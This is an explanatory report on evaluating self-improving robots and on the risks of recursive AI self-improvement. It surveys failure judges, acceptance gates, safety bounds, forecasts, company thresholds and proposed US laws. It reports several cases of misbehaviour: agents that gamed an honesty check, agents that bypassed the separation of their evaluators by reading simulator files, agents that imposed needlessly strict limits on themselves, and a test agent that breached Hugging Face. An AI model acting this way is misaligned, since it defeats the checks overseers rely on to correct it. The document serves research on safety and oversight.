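Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did no better, all scoring below the general model they were built from, though two were nearly level. One had a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent, on a test in which 79.7 per cent of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled 28 of 30 successful attempts as failures. The detector in *I-FailSense* (2025) was right 90 per cent of the time on test data from the simulator it was trained in, but a version of it scored 0.50 on FailBench. A judge's accuracy on its developers' own data is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy in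 another laboratory.

Cropping the video to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points. A majority vote of the three best models added about as much but cost roughly three times as much to run.

Judges for software make mistakes too. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that when coding agents' checks on their own work reported an error, the checks were right about 93 per cent of the time, but they missed many errors. In *OpenComputer* (2026), 76 of 450 simple computer tasks had a faulty scripted checker, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of these checkers.

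### Correct verdicts on too easy a test

Even a perfect judge gives a misleading score if it sees only easy cases. In *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), coding agents trained policies in simulation and could query an evaluation service while they worked. In 29 of 36 sessions, the final policy beat the first one the agent had tested. When the agents could rehearse the final test, their scores on it stayed within 5 points of their last development scores. Hidden changes to the test caused the drop of 19 to 41 points described earlier. Several agents invented their own disturbances to practise against, but none eliminated the drop.

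In the SEAR experiments on a real two-armed robot, the agents had to reset the scene between attempts, so they also determined how hard their practice was. Six practice runs ended early because the robot had succeeded ten times in a row. When an operator then set up ten new scenes for each resulting policy, only one policy succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in four.

Opus 5 practised pushing a T-shaped block onto a target in scenes that were too easy. Only 10 of the 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 starts. Even a judge that was right every time could therefore have ended practice too soon.

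### Wrong goals, errors, gaming and tampering

A high score can hide four different problems. The table applies a distinction by Luo and colleagues to the arm.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The reward counts only speed, so the arm cracks mugs by grabbing them too hard | People decide what else the score should include |
| Measurement error | The camera image suggests a firm hold when the fingers only brush the mug | Force readings and hand-checked samples |
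| Gaming | Training finds a pose that looks like a firm hold to the camera | A second sensor that plays no part in training |
| Tampering | An agent turns the camera away from a slipping mug or edits the success check | Permissions that keep the agent away from both |

A fix for one problem may not help with another. For example, timing the grasp more precisely won't help if speed is the wrong goal. A system can game its score without intending to deceive, because training favours whatever scores well. Policies trained in a world model can exploit its errors in the same way. Tampering requires access to the judge or to what it observes, so it is a bigger concern when the improver can edit files.

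Coding agents have already behaved this way. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop its agents from making false reports about their own work. One version gamed the honesty check, scoring well without solving the problem. In SEAR's simulated tests, a separate program scored the finished policies on hidden starting positions. Some agents still found ways around this separation, for example by reading the shapes of objects from simulator files, which a real robot does not have.

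### When an improvement invalidates a safeguard

Suppose a monitor stops a robot arm a tenth of a second after an unexpected contact. Engineers test it with a policy that moves the arm at 0.1 metres per second, so the arm travels one more centimetre after contact. A new policy moves the arm at 0.5 metres per second, so it travels five centimetres, far enough to push a mug off the table. The monitor works as before, but the earlier test doesn't show that it is safe with the new policy.

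Other changes can have the same effect. A new reset routine may leave the mug where the arm's usual retreat would knock it over. A force limit that was safe with rubber fingers may let metal ones crack the mug. Luo and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which retraining changes the constants that scale a policy's actions. A limit written in the old units then allows different movements.

Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend testing the policy, sensors, monitor and backup controller together after an update. They also recommend recording the movements the policy proposed as well as those the robot made. If a safety filter keeps correcting a dangerous policy, a record of only the robot's actual movements will make the policy look safe.

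A safeguard can also become too strict. In SEAR, the agents often set limits for themselves after a single bad experience and never tested them again. One agent capped the arm's reach at 0.49 metres with the gripper vertical, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres. The policy failed in both scenes that required a reach beyond the cap. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failed or partly successful attempts in the robot tests and traced 87 of them to a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself.

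Restoring a robot's old software cannot repair physical damage, such as a cracked mug, so safeguards against lasting damage have to act before or during the attempt. Restoring the software may not make the robot safe again either. In SEAR, for example, gripper pads wore through during practice, and an earlier policy that relied on the original grip might drop things once the pads were worn. Luo and colleagues add that an old policy may not work with a newer memory or world model, so engineers have to restore versions that were tested together.

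### Deciding which changes to accept

An *acceptance gate* is a rule for deciding whether a proposed change replaces the current version. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied these gates using a coding agent that operated a simulated robot arm through a screen. A second agent proposed changes to the first agent's harness after reading records of its attempts. Under a champion–challenger rule, a changed harness replaced the current one only if it succeeded more often on the same cases.

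With 100 attempts per evaluation, the rule rejected 22 of 30 proposals. Success on tasks not used for the comparisons rose from 51 to 67 per cent. When the researchers accepted every proposal instead, success on the practice tasks rose from 42 to 47 per cent and then fell to 34 per cent within eight rounds, because each new change built on earlier mistakes.

The rule worked badly with little data. With five attempts per evaluation, one lucky success raises the score by 20 points. The rule accepted a single change, which doubled the practice score from 20 to 40 per cent but left success on the other tasks at 47 per cent, below the original harness's rate. Wei and colleagues ran only one search of each size, so the exact gains are uncertain.

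Other systems use different methods to avoid mistaking lucky results for improvements. *SEES* (2026) divides each simulated task's 50 starting states into 20 for training, 15 for approving changes (five in each of three rounds), and 15 that go unused until the end. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes a rule that accepts a change outright only if the gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error, and sends smaller gains for another test. By its formula, a rise from 70 to 80 successes in 100 attempts would need another test, while a rise to 87 would be accepted outright.

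A gate can also be so strict that it stops the robot from learning. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) used a very simple pushing simulation where a policy had to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. One gate used a general statistical bound based only on the range of possible results. Even if the old and new policies behaved identically on the old tasks, this gate would need 25,374 attempts to approve one early update. At two minutes an attempt, that is about 35 days of robot time. With 2,000 attempts per update, it approved none of 256 updates.

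A second gate ran both policies from the same starting positions and counted how often their results differed. If the new policy failed where the old one succeeded in at least 5 per cent of cases, the chance of seeing no such case in 117 pairs would be at most

0.95¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.0025

An old skill can be shown to have survived with 117 pairs of attempts, or 234 attempts in total, if both attempts in every pair have the same result. This gate approved 81 of the 256 updates. In another experiment, Ma and Wu let each decision affect what the policy learned next.

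| Rule | Updates accepted | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update trained only on the new task | 100% | 28.1% |
| Accept every update that also replays old tasks | 100% | 100.0% |
| Gate that compares matched pairs | 37.1% | 59.6% |
| Very cautious gate | 0% | 31.4% |

Accepting every update was the best policy with some training methods and the worst with others. A gate is most useful when many of the proposed changes are harmful, as they were for Wei and colleagues. If the training method already protects old skills, the learning lost by using a gate can outweigh the benefit. However, the simulation made it easy to learn a new task without disturbing old ones, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a robot.

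Both studies also used simulators to judge success. On a robot, an inaccurate judge makes real gains harder to detect. If the judge is right about 77 per cent of both successes and failures, a rise in the true success rate from 70 to 80 per cent would look like a rise from 60.8 to 66.2 per cent. Under the usual statistical conventions, detecting it would take about 1,240 attempts with each version instead of nearly 300. More attempts won't help if the new policy fails in ways that the judge tends to miss.

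### Small risks add up

A robot that improves over many rounds can cause harm in any of them. Let *Vₖ* be the event that physical harm occurs in round *k*, and *δₖ* an upper limit on its probability. Zhou and colleagues apply a standard result called the union bound:

Pr(V₁ or V₂ or … or V_K) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If the risk in each round is at most 0.1 per cent, the risk over 100 rounds can be as high as 10 per cent. If the rounds are independent and each carries a risk of exactly 0.1 per cent, the total is 9.5 per cent. A lab that allows the same risk in every round would have to hold it to 0.01 per cent to keep the total below 1 per cent.

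The bound doesn't require the rounds to be independent, but each limit must hold for the robot as it is in that round. A limit calculated for last month's policy and an unworn gripper may no longer apply. The limits must also cover resets, recoveries, and tests of changes that the gate later rejects, since any of these can break something.

Testing alone can hardly establish such low risks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 0.1 per cent a round, a lab would need about 3,000 rounds in a row without harm. The count would have to restart after any revision that might change the risk. So the evidence has to come mostly from physical limits, such as motors too weak to injure anyone, or from a trusted model of the robot.

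The same arithmetic applies to mistaken approvals. Ma and Wu limit the total error to 5 per cent over any number of updates by giving each update a smaller share than the last. The first gets about 3 per cent and the tenth about 0.03 per cent, so later updates need stronger evidence.

### What has been tested on robots

Tests on physical robots directly support protected evaluation, because the operator's scenes in SEAR exposed weaknesses that the agents' own practice had not revealed. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes. Ten scenes are also very few, since even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent. The test also has to check for the failures that matter, because a robot can pass while cracking every mug if nobody looks for cracks.

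With separate permissions, the improver can propose changes but can't edit the judge, the safety limits or the rule for approving its own work. ENPIRE's locked services enforced part of this separation on real robots, but nobody compared results with and without the locks. RegenHarness, a system for revising a robot agent's software, stops the updater from weakening its own acceptance rule. It has run on a real quadruped, but Luo and colleagues say that deployment did not measure whether revisions helped. Permissions take engineering work to maintain, and they fail if the agent finds another route to what they protect.

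Limits that act while the robot moves have a longer record. Luo and colleagues describe one method that learns to predict safety violations and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk gets too high. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a surgical robot. Another method, tested on a ground rover, switches to a simpler controller when the learned one gives a potentially unsafe command. These methods can block useful movements, and they work only if the sensors, predictions and backup controller are good enough. The tests support these safeguards on the machines tested, but do not show that they will still work after a robot revises its own learning procedure.

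People can take control of a robot, demonstrate a correction, check an outcome or approve a change. In HIL-SERL, a training method tested on real robots, people intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. But their help can mislead training. If a robot arm begins to drop a mug and a person completes the lift, counting the whole attempt as a success rewards the bad grasp. A method called TORL-VLA avoids this by giving the policy no credit for success that came after a person took over.

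There is less evidence about how well people approve changes than about how well they rescue attempts. A reviewer has to understand what a change could affect, and a robot that proposes dozens of changes a day could overwhelm a small team. Zhou and colleagues suggest deciding separately whether to keep an update for further development and whether to let it move a physical robot. People could then concentrate on the second decision, while automatic tests handle most of the first.

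Rechecking safeguards between generations is still mostly a proposal. Luo and colleagues recommend recording which version of each component a safety test covered, and marking the test as out of date when any of those components changes. They found no study that had tried this over several generations of a robot that revises its own learning procedure. Researchers could start by making known changes, such as fitting a stiffer gripper or a faster policy, and counting how many of the outdated tests the record flags before the robot moves.

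## Acceleration, loss of control and proposed limits

A robot arm that outgrows its safeguards might break a mug or injure someone nearby. The argument that recursive self-improvement (RSI) could end in catastrophe is mostly about AI systems that do AI research. It has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI.
2. Progress speeds up, because each better system does more of that work.
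3. Safety research, company oversight and governments fall behind.
4. Flaws pass from each system to the successors it builds, until people can no longer correct or stop them.

Someone can find each of the four steps likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent, which is still a very high risk for a catastrophe.

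### How soon AI could take over the research

AI already does much of the work at AI companies, though people direct it. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's model research and development (Associated Press, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

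The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now thinks that some time in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI company will probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Its biggest single reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. From METR's estimate of AI's share in this speedup, the group calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast.

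The date is much less certain than the trend. A true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave this milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance for 2027 a little below 50 per cent.

### When a loop accelerates

More AI researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy improvements run out. Economists describe this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from the same chips. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

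Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained in a 2023 talk at Anthropic when AI self-improvement would accelerate. Suppose an AI that does research needs three months to write three papers, which together double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two copies of it. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, so progress speeds up even though the work got harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows.

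In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, and twice as many researchers share the work. So

time for the next doubling = time for this one × 2^(1/r) / 2

Davidson's two cases correspond to an *r* of about 2.4 and 0.7. The table continues them for five doublings, with a case in between.

| *r* | Months for each doubling | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0, 4.0, 5.3, 7.1, 9.5 | 28.9 months |
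| 1.2 | 3.0, 2.7, 2.4, 2.1, 1.9 | 12.1 months |
| 2.4 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 | 7.8 months |

The model assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays the same and that *r* never changes. If people still do an essential part of the work, doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the effort, and the loop can slow down even with *r* above 1. Also, *r* can't stay that high forever, because at a constant 1.2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 27 months.

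A slowing loop could still be dangerous. If *r* were 0.7 and AI researchers achieved the first doubling at ten times the current human pace, they would still achieve the fifth at about three times the current human pace.

The evidence on *r* does not settle which case is realistic. Davidson cited Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition programs, in which a second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That puts *r* just above 1, but the data were noisy and came from one narrow task. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research group Forethought, used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both cases. Past data may also overstate *r*, because researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers and probably contributed to the gains.

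### Whether computing power would hold it back

Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to a sudden acceleration. AI research depends on trial runs that can take weeks, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. In an extreme version of this objection, extra thinking could never make progress more than two or three times as fast.

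AI researchers might get around the shortage of computing power by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given kind. But the gain in efficiency helps less if an idea has to be tested on a nearly full-size model, because full-size models keep growing.

In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how far researchers could replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, researchers could replace it fairly easily, but they could hardly replace it when Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often small experiments predict the results of large ones, which the companies could measure from their own records.

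Training a new model from scratch is a smaller obstacle. Davidson calculates that if AI researchers made training 10,000 times more efficient, a company could cut a three-month training run to one month and still keep a gain of more than 3,000 times. Better prompts and tools need no retraining, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed.

### Why robots would improve more slowly

Acceleration is more limited in robots, because physical trials don't speed up when the improver works faster. Suppose an improver takes 20 hours to write a revision, and a robot arm needs 19 hours of grasping to test it. If the improver becomes ten times faster, the cycle falls from 39 hours to 21. Even if writing the revision took no time, the cycle would still take 19 hours, so the pace would only about double.

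More robots can run more trials at once, but the gain may be less than proportional, as it was in ENPIRE. Some tests also can't run in parallel. To learn how rubber fingers grip after a year of normal use, someone has to wait a year or trust an artificial wear test.

Robots that build robots could ease the limit on physical trials. If a fleet could build another fleet of the same size in a year, the capacity for trials would double every year without extra human labour. Robots that built chip factories could ease the limit on computing power in the same way. But each doubling would also require more metal, electricity and factory space, so the speed of construction would limit growth. Current robots are a long way from this. ENPIRE's robots can seat a graphics card in a motherboard, but this is only one step in assembling a computer and is very different from making the chip.

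Anthropic expects robotics to follow soon after recursive self-improvement in software, with rising returns and falling costs, but does not estimate the delay. In the meantime, an AI system could do serious harm without a body, for example through cyberattacks.

### Whether oversight can keep up

If progress accelerates, there is less time for safety reviews. In the fastest case in the table, a two-month review would still be under way when the third doubling finished. Davidson also warned that the worst capabilities could appear just as current safety methods stopped working because people could no longer understand what the systems were doing.

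Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight is already getting harder as it becomes more difficult to understand why models do what they do. Some AI companies have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received all of it, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

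The experiments by Claude's agents on supervising stronger models suggest that AI can speed up safety research too. People disagree about how much time that research needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI's help. Neither can measure how much of the problem remains.

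### How flaws could reach successors

Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare cases of misaligned behaviour become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Whether this happens depends on how much of a flaw each generation passes on. Suppose a model secretly breaks its instructions in one task in 1,000. If each successor does so twice as often as the model before it, the seventh successor will do so in about 13 per cent of tasks, but if the rate halves each time, it will do so in fewer than one in 100,000.

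Nobody has measured this rate over several generations of models that build each other. The faulty success check in SEAR persisted only through an agent's notes. A flaw in a model's weights is harder to find and remove than a bad note.

Successors won't inevitably inherit their predecessors' flaws, because people could test each one and retrain those with flaws. The danger is greatest if the models also build the tests. A model with a blind spot may write a test with the same blind spot, and the measured flaw rate would then fall while the true rate rose. Anthropic admits that people might be unable to tell whether flaws were becoming rarer or more common.

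Loss of control is the step with the least direct evidence, and a flawed successor would still have to escape human control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking skills. The breach shows that containment can fail, but not that an AI system could keep control against people trying to stop it.

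### Is the danger overstated?

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus argued in November 2025 that a well-known scenario from the AI Futures Project was a work of fiction. He thought it possible but extremely unlikely, and said such stories help AI companies raise money. One of the scenario's creators had already moved the forecast later. The group has since returned it to 2027, which weakens Marcus's claim that the date no longer held but supports his complaint about how uncertain such forecasts are.

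John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepts that AI has helped build AI for years, but he told the Associated Press that attempts to have models train better models had brought minor improvements rather than creative leaps. His objection to the idea of runaway acceleration is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. That speed-up is still far from runaway, however.

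The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, looks at the same trend and calls full autonomy probably the worst idea in human history. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is among the most alarmed. According to thezvi, he thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. This would require all four steps to happen very fast, and there is little evidence for the last two.

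### Company thresholds

The main AI companies have written thresholds for automated research into their safety frameworks. The table gives those in the 2025 versions.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | AI brings two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 average, in one year |
| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
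| Google DeepMind | AI makes progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Crossing a threshold calls for stronger security or safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold at which the company must also halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Tests of a model's abilities or measurements of the pace of progress could trigger these rules. The tests might give early warning, but companies have to judge whether a model that succeeds on test tasks can do a researcher's job. The measurements are harder to dispute, but they show an acceleration only after it has begun.

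METR estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI at Anthropic, which is close to a doubling but far from OpenAI's fivefold standard. This estimate can't be used to determine whether Anthropic crossed its own higher threshold, because that threshold measures progress as an equivalent increase in training compute, while METR used an index of benchmark scores.

### Anthropic's wait and training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if safety work falls short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

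Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and lets a government agency extend that period.

Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later run with better methods. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, the wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

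Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. In that model, a wait has a limited effect because research continues with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. Training a model to find its own bugs, for example, could serve both safety and other goals. In October, the company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month.

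### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that limits RSI. Company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how much they put into developing new models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research.

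To use the power over capability growth, CAISI would need to measure capability, but benchmark indexes and pretraining loss both miss some kinds of progress. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't stop a company from finding more efficient methods.

Timing is another weakness. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those rules would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects automated research. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the trigger for these orders as a serious and immediate danger.

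Other bills depend on different evidence:

- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. But a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains, it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. The Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with an unreleased model.
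- **Anthropic's own draft**, which leaked in October, would let a court block a model that posed an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A fast but so far harmless acceleration would not qualify.

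These bills would have little effect on most robot research. The Kill Switch Act, for example, applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train. It might cover the language model that revises a robot's learning procedure, but not a small laboratory's robot-control policy.

### Pausing or banning

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. A journalist in Semafor's *View* compared an earlier version of the group's plan to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and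 self-interest.

Amodei also considers full RSI too dangerous for any company to attempt now, but calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some evidence against that worry. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A US slowdown would therefore slow China too, but a lead of about a year would be shorter than the many years Lifland thinks safety requires.

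An international pause would need inspection, and Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Under a ban on superintelligence, inspectors might also recognise a banned system only after someone had built it. A ban on full autonomy would be easier to check in advance, because inspectors could ask who approved each new model and what that person had examined. They would also have to check that the reviewers understood what they were approving, which could be difficult because Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it.
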